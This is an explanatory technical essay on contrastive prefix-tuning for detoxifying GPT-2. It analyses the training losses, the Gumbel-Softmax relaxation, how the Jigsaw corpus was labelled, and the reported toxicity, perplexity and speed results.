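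With the same difference of 0.1 per token, a five-token comment has a gap of only 0.5, a posterior of 0.622 and a loss of 0.474. The discriminative loss pushes the prefixes about 56 times as strongly on this comment as on the 50-token one. Short insults such as "You are an idiot" should therefore keep shaping the prefixes after long comments have largely stopped contributing. This may help detoxification, because a short insult contains few harmless words that the prefixes could use to create a gap.

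Krause and colleagues remove this dependence on length. They divide each log-probability by the number of tokens and multiply it by a scale $\alpha$ that the model learns during training, so that the gap becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{GeDi}}=\frac{\alpha}{T}\bigl(\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x\mid\bar y)\bigr)$$

With $\alpha=1$, a difference of 0.1 per token gives a gap of 0.1 for a comment of any length. The posterior is then 0.525 and the loss 0.644, so there is still plenty to learn. However, training can also raise $\alpha$, and at $\alpha=50$ the same difference again gives a gap of 5. Length normalization therefore makes short and long comments count equally, but on its own it doesn't ensure that the model develops strong preferences. Krause and colleagues adopted it because it made their method more robust to texts of different lengths.

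Krause and colleagues' guide model, GeDi, also uses the contrast differently. It computes the posterior for each candidate token during generation, and a separate setting can amplify that posterior. A contrastive prefix has no such setting, so the strength of its effect is fixed once training ends.

### Gaps that leave the non-toxic prefix unchanged

The discriminative loss depends only on the difference between a comment's log-probabilities under the two prefixes, so it can fall without any improvement in the non-toxic prefix, which is the one people will use. For example, a non-toxic comment might have a log-probability of −40 under the non-toxic prefix and −41 under the toxic one. If training lowers the second value to −45, the loss falls from 0.313 to 0.007, even though the non-toxic prefix and the text the model would generate with it haven't changed.

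On toxic comments the same thing can happen in the opposite direction, and here the language-model loss encourages it. Suppose a toxic comment starts at −40 under both prefixes. The language-model loss trains the toxic prefix to imitate the comment, which raises the figure under that prefix to −35. The gap is now 5, and the push that keeps the non-toxic prefix away from the comment has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.0013 before that prefix has learned to avoid it.

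The formula does not determine how much of the gap each prefix contributes. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the discriminative loss did reduce measured toxicity, so it evidently had some effect on the non-toxic prefix. A more direct check would compare the probability of toxic comments not used in training under the non-toxic prefix with their probability under the frozen model alone. If the two were equal, the prefix would not have learned to avoid those comments, however well the pair of prefixes classified them.

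### What the language-model loss prevents

If Qian and colleagues had used the discriminative loss alone, both prefixes could have become worse at producing English. For example, the log-probability of a non-toxic comment might fall from −40 to −60 under the non-toxic prefix and from −41 to −65 under the toxic prefix. The discriminative loss would improve from 0.313 to 0.007, although the comment would be almost 500 million times less probable under the non-toxic prefix. With the language-model loss included, the total loss would rise from about 32.1 to 48.0, so training would discourage this change.

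Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, does something close to this. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses DPO for detoxification, with a toxic sentence as the worse text and a rewritten version as the better one. The DPO loss has the same form as the discriminative loss, the negative logarithm of a sigmoid of a gap. But DPO compares two texts under one model, measured against the original model, while Qian and colleagues compare one text under two prefixes.

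Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training with a loss based on a gap can make the preferred answer much less likely. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a larger experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

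The usual remedy, which Qian and colleagues had already built in, is to add a language-model loss on the preferred text. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) also does this and calls the loss an anchoring term. Razin and colleagues' analysis supports adding such a term, but in their refusal experiment, removing training pairs whose two answers the model represented too similarly worked better.

For contrastive prefixes, the anchor keeps non-toxic comments probable under the non-toxic prefix, but no penalty stops that prefix from making toxic comments, including the ordinary words in them, extremely improbable. Afanasyev and Iov address the same problem in preference training, where rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct, by adding a separate penalty for pushing the probability of a rejected answer's tokens too low. Qian and colleagues rely instead on the push against toxic comments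 fading as the gap widens, and on non-toxic comments restoring the probability of words that both kinds of comment share. If that protection is incomplete, the model may also avoid harmless words after a provocative prompt, which would make its output less fluent.

When Krause and colleagues gave the language-model loss less weight relative to the other loss, their models classified text better but had worse perplexity on unseen text. They used a weight of 0.6 for the language-model loss in their detoxification guide, and Qian and colleagues used 0.8, but these weights aren't directly comparable because the two methods add up tokens differently.

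The language-model loss also trains the prefix to reproduce whatever else the training comments have in common. Krause and colleagues trained a model on movie reviews and had it continue the openings of book chapters in a positive tone. Human raters thought that 55% of the continuations resembled movie reviews when the model was trained with the language-model loss alone, and 61% when the discriminative loss was added. A feature that positive and negative reviews share raises both log-probabilities equally and cancels out of the gap between them, so the discriminative loss does not train the model to avoid it. When they used the same models to guide GPT-2 XL, the contrast between positive and negative canceled the shared style during generation, and only 2% of the positive continuations resembled reviews. Generation with a contrastive prefix does not include that comparison, so the prefix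 may make a news story or a novel sound like an online comment even when it removes the insults.

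## Training prefixes without labels

The discriminative loss needs a human-supplied label for every comment. Qian and colleagues also describe a way to train the two prefixes on the text of the comments alone. A second network estimates which prefix suits each comment, and the frozen model then predicts the comment's words with that prefix in place. If one prefix specializes in toxic comments and the other in non-toxic ones, the non-toxic prefix can detoxify the model in the same way as a prefix trained with labels.

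### Treating the label as a hidden choice

A latent variable is an unrecorded quantity that helps explain the data. Here, the latent variable $z$ is the index of the prefix that corresponds to a comment.

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) had introduced a design of this kind, the VQ-VAE, for images, video and speech. An encoder converts an image into a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a trained codebook. A decoder then rebuilds the image from those entries. In one experiment the codebook had only 512 entries, so they had to capture whatever was most useful for rebuilding images.

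In the prefix method, the codebook has just two entries, which are the prefixes themselves. Training on a comment goes as follows:

1. The encoder, a pretrained GPT-2 with an added linear layer, converts the comment into a vector.
2. The program measures the distance from this vector to each prefix.
3. It converts the distances into probabilities, with the nearer prefix more probable, and chooses a prefix accordingly.
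4. The frozen model predicts the comment token by token with the chosen prefix in place.
5. The program computes the losses and uses their gradients to adjust the prefixes and the encoder.

A choice between two prefixes carries one bit, far too little to store a comment. "Reconstructing" the comment therefore means predicting each token from the tokens before it, with some help from the prefix. The encoder is used only during training.

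### Why a hard choice blocks gradients

Suppose the encoder's vector lies at a distance of 1 from prefix A and 2 from prefix B, and the program picks the nearer prefix. If a small change to the encoder moves the first distance to 1.01, the program still picks A and the loss stays the same. The derivative is therefore zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the encoder. The choice flips and the loss jumps where the two distances are equal, so the derivative doesn't exist there.

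Van den Oord and colleagues worked around this by copying the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output, as if the lookup were not there. Qian and colleagues instead used the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) presented in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It replaces the choice with a set of weights:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\bigl((-d_k+g_k)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_r\exp\bigl((-d_r+g_r)/\tau\bigr)}$$

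Here $d_k$ is the distance to prefix $k$, $g_k$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Without the noise and with $\tau=1$, distances of 1 to A and 2 to B give weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The noise makes these weights random. If it is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, the weights are 0.668 and 0.332. If it is −0.5 and 1.2, the two weights are swapped. Over many draws, A has the larger weight 73.1% of the time, just as if the program had drawn a prefix using the original weights as probabilities. But the noisy weights change smoothly with the distances, so gradients can reach the encoder.

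A lower temperature brings the weights closer to a hard choice. At $\tau=0.5$, the first draw gives 0.802 and 0.198 instead of 0.668 and 0.332. Jang and colleagues note that lowering the temperature also makes the gradients more erratic, so they recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training. Qian and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.5.

In the paper's diagram of the method, the program multiplies each prefix by its weight, so the frozen model receives a blend of the two prefixes during training. For a comment equally far from both prefixes, the smaller weight is at least 0.1 in 80% of draws at a temperature of 1, and in half of draws at 0.5. When the model generates text, it receives a single unblended prefix, so the training conditions only approximate how people will use the prefixes.

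An exact alternative is to compute the loss under every option and average the results, weighting each by its option's probability. Jang and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation when there are many options. With two prefixes it adds little, particularly since one of the losses below already requires the comment's probability under both.

### The three losses

The total loss for a comment is

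$$L=0.8\,L_{LM}+\omega\,L_{KL}+2.0\,L_c$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. The language-model loss $L_{LM}$ is the same as before, except that the encoder supplies the prefix instead of a label. It keeps both prefixes able to produce plausible comments. It also trains the encoder, because choosing the prefix that predicts a comment better lowers the loss.

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the encoder's weights, written $q$, with a uniform prior that gives each prefix a probability of 0.5. For two prefixes it is

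$$L_{KL}=\log 2+q_1\log q_1+q_2\log q_2$$

This is 0 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.368 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.693 for 1 and 0. The term discourages the encoder from putting nearly all the weight on one prefix too early. If one prefix were slightly better at the start by chance, the encoder might assign it every comment, and the other would never be trained. The penalty keeps some weight on the less favored prefix, but it is weak. Even at the final setting of $\omega$, it adds at most 0.069 to a total that can exceed 100 for a long comment.

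Neither of these terms makes the two prefixes different from each other. Both could learn to imitate comments in general, and the encoder's choice would then make no difference. The unsupervised contrastive loss penalizes this outcome:

$$L_c=\max\bigl(m-|p(z\mid x)-p(\bar z\mid x)|,\,0\bigr)^2$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the same posterior probability as in the discriminative loss, and $\bar z$ is the opposite prefix. The margin $m$ is a fixed target for the difference between the two posteriors. Qian and colleagues do not report its value, so assume 0.8:

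| Posteriors of the two prefixes | Difference | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, the difference is 0.6 below the margin, and 0.6² is 0.36. Once the posteriors reach 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is zero and no longer pushes them apart. As with the discriminative loss, small differences spread over a long comment are enough to reach that point.

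The KL term and the contrastive loss need not conflict, even though one favors even probabilities and the other uneven ones, because the KL term applies to the encoder's weights and the contrastive loss applies to posteriors computed from the frozen model's predictions.

The contrastive loss is also symmetric, meaning it is the same for posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 as for 0.9 and 0.1, so training raises whichever posterior is already higher. If a toxic comment is slightly more probable under the non-toxic prefix, training can reinforce that mistake, which the discriminative loss would correct if labels were available. Even so, unsupervised prefixes trained without the contrastive loss failed to reduce toxicity in the 2022 tests.

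### Hiding half of the words

Powerful language models tend to ignore latent variables. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained a network to encode each sentence as a vector and predict each word from that vector and the words before it. In nearly all training runs, the vector carried no information by the end, because the preceding words alone were enough for good predictions.

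A prefix has the same problem. After "You are a stupid", the frozen model can already infer that the comment is abusive without a prefix. In theory, specifying which of two kinds of comment follows lowers an ideal model's total loss per comment by at most log 2, or 0.69, on average, regardless of length, because the early words soon reveal the kind anyway.

Bowman and colleagues tried two remedies, and Qian and colleagues used versions of both. One is to hide some of the preceding words during training, so that the latent variable has information to add at every position. When Bowman and colleagues hid all of the preceding words, the latent vector lowered perplexity from more than 600 to 380, whereas it brought no improvement on unseen text when all words were visible. Qian and colleagues masked each input token with a probability of 0.5, so the frozen model had to predict every token of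 the comment from, on average, half of the earlier ones.

The other remedy is to start with a very small weight on the KL term and raise it gradually. The encoder can then begin to make confident choices before the KL term penalizes them heavily. Bowman and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 1, while the prefix method ends at 0.1.

Masking might make the output less fluent. During training, the chance that ten consecutive input tokens are all visible is about 1 in 1,000, but in use nothing is hidden. A prefix that has learned to make up for missing context could steer the model more strongly than necessary when the context is complete. Qian and colleagues did not test the effect of masking separately.

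### How unsupervised the method is

Training uses no labels, but it still depends on human decisions. The researchers chose to train two prefixes because they already knew they wanted to separate toxic from non-toxic text. Training does not determine which prefix will produce toxic text, so they checked by hand afterwards. A few samples from each prefix should be enough for this check, but a person has to judge whether they are toxic.

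The choice of corpus matters more. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, describes the Jigsaw comments as a resource for studying personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss improvements to articles. Datasets of this kind were also built to contain a higher share of abuse than Wikipedia does. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes how this was done for a closely related set of labels. Annotators judged only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments to be personal attacks. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for such attacks. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which brought the combined share to 11.7%.

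According to *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018), the toxicity labels in the same project also come from a sample enriched with banned users' comments, and 9.6% of the 159,686 comments are toxic. Because of this enrichment, *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) calls the toxic share of about 10% an artificial ratio.

The decisions of Wikipedia's moderators thus indirectly labeled the corpus. If only 1% of the comments were toxic, as in the random sample, a method that looks for two kinds of comment would be much less likely to separate them by toxicity. The training is more accurately called "label-free" than "unsupervised", and whether the method would work on ordinary, unselected text remains an open question.

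### A uniform prior and a toxic minority

Even after this enrichment, toxic comments are a small minority. Noever (2018), in *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection*, counted 159,571 training comments in the Jigsaw challenge data, of which 89.83% had none of the toxicity labels. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes the dataset as the most imbalanced in its collection. Qian and colleagues do not mention rebalancing it, yet they use a prior under which toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common.

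Research on images suggests that this could cause problems. *Elastic-InfoGAN* (Ojha, Singh and colleagues, 2019) studied InfoGAN, a network that learns to generate images in a fixed number of unlabeled groups. InfoGAN draws a group at random from a prior for each image it generates, so a uniform prior forces the groups to be equally large. When some handwritten digits were much rarer than others, the uniform prior led to redundant and incoherent groups.

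The KL term in the prefix method is less strict. It applies to each comment separately and equals 0.693 for a confident choice of either prefix. Its average is therefore the same whether the encoder assigns 90% of comments to one prefix or divides them evenly. The uniform prior allows the right split but doesn't help the encoder find it. With a prior of 0.9 and 0.1, the KL term for confident choices would average 0.325 per comment for a 90:10 split and 1.204 for an even one, so training would favor the realistic proportions.

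The prior also enters the posterior in the contrastive loss, where it matters mostly for comments that are hard to classify. Suppose a comment's log-probability is higher by 1 under the toxic prefix. With equal priors, the posterior for "toxic" is 0.731. If only one comment in ten is toxic, it should be 0.232. At a gap of 5, the two posteriors are 0.993 and 0.943.

The language-model loss may be a greater obstacle than the prior. Knowing which side of an even split a comment falls on can lower the average loss of an ideal model that sees all the preceding words by up to 0.693, but for a 90:10 split the limit is 0.325. If the corpus also divides clearly into equal halves, such as long and short comments, learning that division could reduce the loss more than separating out the toxic tenth.

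Ojha and colleagues replaced the fixed prior with class probabilities that the network learned during training. This alone didn't reliably solve the problem, because the network sometimes grouped digits by their rotation rather than their identity. They also had to add a loss that trained the network to treat altered versions of the same image alike.

### When the prefixes learn a different split

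All three losses reward dividing the corpus into two distinguishable kinds of text, but none refers to toxicity. *Which Clustering Do You Want?* (Dasgupta and Ng, 2014) describes the general problem that a program grouping documents without guidance will follow the most prominent difference among them. Its example is film reviews, which may spend most of their length on the plot and state an opinion only at the end, so the program may group them by plot instead of sentiment. Many reviews also contain both praise and criticism, which makes sentiment harder to detect.

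Qian and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained unsupervised prefixes on film reviews from IMDb. They generated 675 continuations per prefix, and a separately trained classifier judged whether each was positive or negative. Only 40.7% of the continuations from the "negative" prefix were negative. Without any prefix, the frozen model produced 43.8%, so the prefix did not make negative text more common at all. The "positive" prefix reached 77.6%, against 56.2% for the frozen model, which looks like a success until the two prefixes are put on the same scale:

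| Method | Positive text with the positive prefix | Positive text with the negative prefix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 77.6% | 59.3% | 18.3 points |
| Unsupervised, without the contrastive loss | 64.1% | 45.1% | 19.0 points |
| Text prefixes such as "This is a negative review:" | 74.4% | 28.4% | 46.0 points |
| Supervised, 24 labeled reviews per sentiment | 81.3% | 33.1% | 48.2 points |
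| Supervised, all 11,250 labeled reviews | 83.3% | 20.1% | 63.2 points |

Both unsupervised prefixes made the model's output more positive. The contrastive loss is meant to push the prefixes apart, but it did not increase the difference in sentiment between them. The prefixes probably moved apart in some respect that is only loosely related to sentiment. Qian and colleagues similarly suspect that the difference between positive and negative reviews is too subtle for the encoder, whose implicit criterion for sorting them "may not be exactly the sentiment". Training with 48 labeled reviews was enough to avoid this failure, and so was using two plain sentences with no training.

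Film reviews had already proved difficult for another label-free method. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney classified reviews by whether their phrases were more closely associated with "excellent" or "poor". Accuracy was 84% for automobile reviews but 66% for film reviews.

Toxicity is probably easier to find because it shows in the choice of words. Noever compared 28 simple features of the Jigsaw comments, including punctuation, length and emotional tone, and found that the number of words from a list of bad words was the best predictor of the toxicity labels. This fits the much better results for detoxification. But a split that separates texts by their swear words may put politely worded contempt on the non-toxic side, and the non-toxic prefix would then learn to produce it.

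*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) reports the same difficulty with methods that search a language model's activations, without labels, for a signal of what the model knows to be true. The methods found whatever feature was most prominent, and the paper proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition on which a leading method relies. The contrastive loss has a comparable weakness, because any split that produces confident posteriors will satisfy it. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the prefixes have separated toxic from non-toxic text, and someone has to check the text they generate.

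### Adding partial labels

Qian and colleagues combined the two methods for cases where each training text has only some of the labels they need. They wanted to control sentiment and topic together, but one of their datasets had only sentiment labels and the other only topic labels. For a text with a known topic, the label identifies the topic prefix, and the encoder estimates the sentiment prefix. The known label also makes it possible to train the encoder directly, with an additional loss:

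$$L_{enc}=-\log q(z_{sup}=y\mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the known label, and $q(z_{sup}=y\mid x)$ is the probability that the encoder gives the matching prefix, computed with an ordinary softmax over the distances. The loss is 0.693 when this probability is 0.5 and 0.105 when it is 0.9. This loss trains the encoder to choose the prefix for the intended attribute, which the unsupervised contrastive loss cannot do.

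The combined training also included the language-model and discriminative losses, but not the unsupervised contrastive loss. Only the encoder was trained for the first 80,000 steps, so that its choices would be reasonable before they affected the prefixes. The encoder and prefixes were then trained together for another 80,000 steps.

When the target was negative sentiment, 81.2% of the continuations were negative and 76.9% were on topic. Training the sentiment and topic prefixes separately and placing them one after the other gave 66.0% and 64.9%. Without the encoder loss, 78.2% were negative and 86.1% were on topic, but perplexity rose from 41 to 78. Qian and colleagues did not try this version on toxicity, where a small labeled sample could guide the split while most comments remained unlabeled.

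## Toxicity and fluency in the 2022 test of contrastive prefixes

Qian and colleagues tested both versions of their method, with and without labels, in one detoxification experiment. They kept GPT-2 medium frozen and trained the prefixes on the Jigsaw comments. For test prompts, they used the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts but removed every prompt with a toxicity score above 0.5, which left 203 that are fairly harmless on their own. The whole subset has 1,199 prompts according to *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), so this filter removed about five in six.

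Each method produced 20 continuations per prompt, or 4,060 in total, each at most 20 tokens long. The Perspective API scored their toxicity, and GPT-2 large was used to measure their perplexity. Qian and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 and reported one run per method.

### What the toxicity percentage counts

Qian and colleagues report toxicity as a percentage but don't define the measure. *Text Detoxification in Natural Language Processing* (Qian, 2022), a dissertation that describes the same experiment, doesn't define it either.

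The percentage is almost certainly neither average maximum toxicity nor toxicity probability, the two standard measures. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), for example, computes both over 25 continuations per prompt. GPT-2 had already produced very toxic text from every challenging prompt, so with 20 new continuations per prompt the frozen model should have scored close to 90% on average maximum toxicity and 100% on toxicity probability, but its reported figure is 57.4%.

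The two remaining possibilities are the average toxicity score of all 4,060 continuations, multiplied by 100, and the share of continuations that score 0.5 or more. In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) reprint Qian and colleagues' numbers as average toxicity. They also trained their own plain prefixes and measured an average toxicity of 49.2% on prompts selected in the same way, close to the 51.7% in the 2022 experiment. This makes the average the likelier reading, although the 2023 continuations were longer and the training comments came from a different Jigsaw collection.

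Mean toxicity and the toxic rate can differ considerably. On the full challenging subset, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* reports a mean toxicity of 0.458 and a toxic rate of 0.588 for Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. For Qwen3-4B, another small model, the paper's detoxification method reduced the mean to 0.122 and the toxic rate to 0.003. A toxicity of 21.7% in the 2022 results therefore does not necessarily mean that a fifth of the continuations were toxic.

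### The results

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Perplexity relative to the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 57.4% | 37.18 | 1.00 |
| Text prefix | 62.3% | 39.00 | 1.05 |
| Plain prefix-tuning | 51.7% | 78.67 | 2.12 |
| Contrastive prefixes, all labeled comments | 21.7% | 85.34 | 2.30 |
| Contrastive prefixes, 1,000 comments per label | 31.1% | 69.16 | 1.86 |
| Contrastive prefixes, 24 comments per label | 18.8% | 95.34 | 2.56 |
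| Contrastive prefixes, no labels | 17.6% | 100.18 | 2.69 |
| No labels and no contrastive loss | 60.1% | 76.66 | 2.06 |
| PPLM | 30.0% | 148.50 | 3.99 |
| GeDi | 20.5% | 166.01 | 4.47 |

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. If the percentage is a share of continuations, treating all 4,060 as independent gives the frozen model's 57.4% a standard error of about 0.8 points. But continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other, and if they all behaved alike, the error would be about 3.5 points. Training another prefix with a different seed would add an unknown amount of variation. The drop from 51.7% to 21.7% is far too large to be sampling noise, but the order of the four lowest figures, from 17.6% to 21.7%, could easily change in a second run.

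Toxicity was 4.9 points higher with the text prefix "This is a non-toxic comment:" than without it, even though similar sentences had worked for controlling sentiment. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so the sentence may have served mainly as a cue that an online comment would follow.

### What each loss cost

Plain prefix-tuning lowered toxicity by 5.7 points and more than doubled perplexity. Adding the discriminative loss lowered toxicity by another 30 points and raised perplexity by about 8%, from 78.67 to 85.34. The discriminative loss accounts for 84% of the total reduction in toxicity but only 14% of the rise in perplexity.

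The same calculation gives a less favorable result for the label-free prefixes. Without the unsupervised contrastive loss, they raised perplexity to 76.66 and left toxicity 2.7 points above the frozen model's. Adding the loss lowered toxicity by 42.5 points and raised perplexity by a further 31%. The loss therefore accounted for all of the reduction in toxicity and 37% of the total rise in perplexity.

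Independent runs on other attributes also suggest that the discriminative loss does little harm to fluency. Zhong and colleagues wrote their own version because Qian and colleagues had not released code. Compared with plain prefix-tuning, their contrastive prefixes had 8% lower perplexity on sentiment and 9% higher perplexity on topic. In *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023), contrastive training raised perplexity by 6% on sentiment and 5% on topic. Neither study repeated the detoxification experiment with contrastive prefixes, and Zhong and colleagues copied the original figures.

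### Why plain prefix-tuning doubled perplexity

The most likely explanation is that the prefix learned to imitate the comments it was trained on. The Jigsaw comments come from Wikipedia discussions, while the test prompts come from web pages. GPT-2 large will assign a low probability to a continuation of a news sentence written in the style of a talk-page comment, even if the English is correct. Qian and colleagues did not test this explanation, but several results support it.

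Prefix-tuning doesn't always raise perplexity. When Qian and colleagues trained plain prefixes on film reviews, perplexity was 13.74 for positive text and 14.07 for negative, compared with 13.63 for the frozen model. Their prompts were short openings such as "The book", which a review can continue naturally. In *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, plain prefixes for sentiment lowered perplexity from 68.52 to 21.82.

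The two detoxification prefixes trained without a contrast between attributes also had nearly the same perplexity, 78.67 and 76.66. One learned only from comments labeled non-toxic, and the other from unlabeled comments with half their words hidden. Both were trained with the language-model loss on comments from the same collection.

In the dissertation, Qian similarly attributes GeDi's poor fluency to a guide model that was trained on Wikipedia comments but had to continue web text. Qian notes that the prefixes were trained on the same comments but does not extend the explanation to them. Zhong and colleagues do say that prefixes in general absorb features of their training corpus and overfit to it. Perplexity was 92.20 with their plain detoxification prefix and 48.29 when they used their trained prefixes only to adjust the frozen model's word probabilities. Overfitting may not explain all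 of the difference, because their adjustment also favors words that are already probable, which lowers perplexity by itself.

A direct test would be to train a plain prefix on non-toxic web text instead of comments. If imitation of the comments is the main cause, perplexity should stay much closer to 37.

### Whether avoiding abuse must raise perplexity

A successful method must arguably do badly on this measure, because the scoring model, GPT-2 large, has not been detoxified. After "So, I'm starting to think she's full of", it too assigns a high probability to an abusive word, so it will score any polite alternative as less fluent. The test prompts make this worse because they were selected for leading to abuse.

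The size of the effect can be estimated. Suppose that the scoring model gives the abusive word a probability of 0.5 and the polite alternative 0.05, and that the other 19 tokens of the continuation are equally probable either way. The probability of the whole continuation falls by a factor of 10, and its perplexity rises by a factor of

$$10^{1/20}\approx 1.12$$

or 12%. Avoidance can therefore easily explain the 8% that the discriminative loss added, which corresponds to replacing one word in each 20-token continuation with a word about five times less probable. The 31% added by the unsupervised contrastive loss would take two replacements per continuation, each about 15 times less probable. That is a lot, but not implausible for prompts like these.

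Perplexity rose much more under plain prefix-tuning, by a factor of 2.12. If the reported averages describe a typical 20-token continuation, the whole continuation became roughly three million times less probable, which is too large a change to come from replacing one or two words. More importantly, the plain prefix avoided very little abuse, since toxicity fell by only 5.7 points. The label-free prefix without the contrastive loss doubled perplexity while toxicity went up slightly, so avoiding abuse cannot explain its loss of fluency.

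In a later experiment on dialogue, prefixes also raised perplexity without reducing toxicity. Qian and Yan (2022), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, trained prefixes for DialoGPT, a chat model built from Reddit conversations. Its average toxicity score was 0.156 without a prefix, 0.158 with a plain prefix and 0.157 with contrastive prefixes. Perplexity rose from 110.43 without a prefix to 161.73 with the plain prefix and 183.91 with contrastive prefixes. This was a harder test for the method, because DialoGPT's developers had already filtered offensive text out of its training data. The "unsafe" label also covered both replies that were offensive themselves and replies that agreed with an offensive message. The result shows that a prefix can make text less fluent without making it less toxic, but not that contrastive prefixes fail whenever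 the labels are clean.

The data from the 2022 experiment would allow a better check. Without a prefix, the frozen model must have produced many non-toxic continuations of the same 203 prompts, and their perplexity would show how improbable non-toxic text is after these prompts. If that perplexity were around 80, avoidance would be a sufficient explanation after all.

### Why 24 comments seemed to work better than 1,000

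Contrastive prefixes trained on only 24 toxic and 24 non-toxic comments gave a toxicity of 18.8%. Toxicity was 31.1% with 1,000 of each and 21.7% with the full dataset. Qian and colleagues take the small-data results as evidence that their method is robust to training set size. Toxicity stayed well below the frozen model's 57.4% in every case, but oddly, the smallest set gave the lowest figure.

Among the four versions with contrastive training, perplexity rises as toxicity falls. In order from highest to lowest toxicity, the versions use 1,000 comments per label (perplexity 69.16), all labeled comments (85.34), 24 comments per label (95.34) and no labels (100.18). The versions may therefore differ mainly in how far they push the model away from its usual output, rather than in how well they detect abuse.

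Steering a model strongly but crudely helps more with toxicity than with other attributes. A text has to contain something about sports to count as sports news, but it only has to avoid abuse to count as non-toxic, and vague or incoherent text often does. The other experiments fit this account. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four topics, prefixes trained on 24 examples per topic produced less fluent text than those trained on the full dataset (perplexity of 56.26 versus 22.69) and gave worse control (81.5% of continuations on topic versus 91.6%). Training on 24 film reviews per sentiment also gave weaker control than training on the full set. The small-data prefix outperformed the full-data one only in detoxification, even though its text was less fluent.

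Zhong and colleagues observed a similar reversal. Their method uses a pair of plain prefixes to adjust word probabilities. Toxicity rose as they cut the training set from 5,000 comments per label to 2,000, but with fewer than 1,000 comments and a strong adjustment, the text was less toxic than with 5,000. They also attribute this to detoxification being a matter of avoiding words, and they think a model trained on little data never gives toxic words much probability. This can't fully explain the 2022 result, because the frozen GPT-2 gives toxic words considerable probability without further training.

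Differences in training length may also have affected the results. Qian and colleagues list five passes through the data for their supervised detoxification method and give no separate setting for the small sets. If they used five passes for every set, the prefix trained on 48 comments in batches of eight would have received only 30 updates, compared with 1,250 for the 1,000-comment version and about 100,000 for the full dataset. After 30 small updates, a prefix might still be close to its starting values, and some of its effect could come from having ten nearly arbitrary vectors in front of the prompt.

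Chance may also explain the result, since a different draw of 48 comments might have produced quite different prefixes. Training on repeated draws would measure this variation, and training a prefix on 48 comments with shuffled labels would show how much of the reduction depends on the difference between toxic and non-toxic text. Without such a control, the 18.8% is weak evidence that a few dozen comments are enough to train a prefix to avoid abuse.

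### The claim of high linguistic quality

Qian and colleagues write in their abstract that their methods guide generation "while keeping high linguistic quality". For detoxification, whether this is true depends on the comparison. GeDi had about the same toxicity as the supervised contrastive prefixes (20.5% and 21.7%) but nearly twice the perplexity, and PPLM had higher toxicity and perplexity than these prefixes. Compared with the frozen model, though, the supervised prefixes had 2.3 times the perplexity and the label-free ones had 2.7 times. Qian is somewhat more candid in the dissertation, acknowledging that the label-free method raises GPT-2's perplexity and adding that it still does better than PPLM and GeDi. Qian still describes the supervised method there as maintaining linguistic quality.

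The advantage over guide models may not extend to DExperts, which Qian and colleagues left out of their comparison. On prompts selected in the same way, Zhong and colleagues measured a toxicity of 20.0% and a perplexity of 58.06 for DExperts. They compare these with the copied results for contrastive prefixes, 21.7% and 85.34, but their continuations ran to 50 tokens instead of 20. Later words have more context and are usually easier to predict, so the longer continuations may explain some of the difference in perplexity.

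In the published example from the detoxification test, the prompt breaks off just as a man replies to someone on Facebook. GeDi's continuation includes an unfinished remark about an NBA team, with a blank where the name should be. With the contrastive prefix, the man replies, "Thanks for your suggestion", and begins to explain what he will do about it. This is polite and in good English, but it sounds like one Wikipedia editor answering another. One would expect that from a prefix that had picked up the style of its training comments, though one can't tell from a single chosen example how common it was.

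### Speed

Prefixes have a clearer advantage in speed. Qian and colleagues report the average time needed to generate one continuation:

| Method | Seconds per continuation | Relative to the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 0.507 | 1.0 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 0.643 | 1.3 |
| GeDi | 0.960 | 1.9 |
| PPLM | 11.212 | 22.1 |

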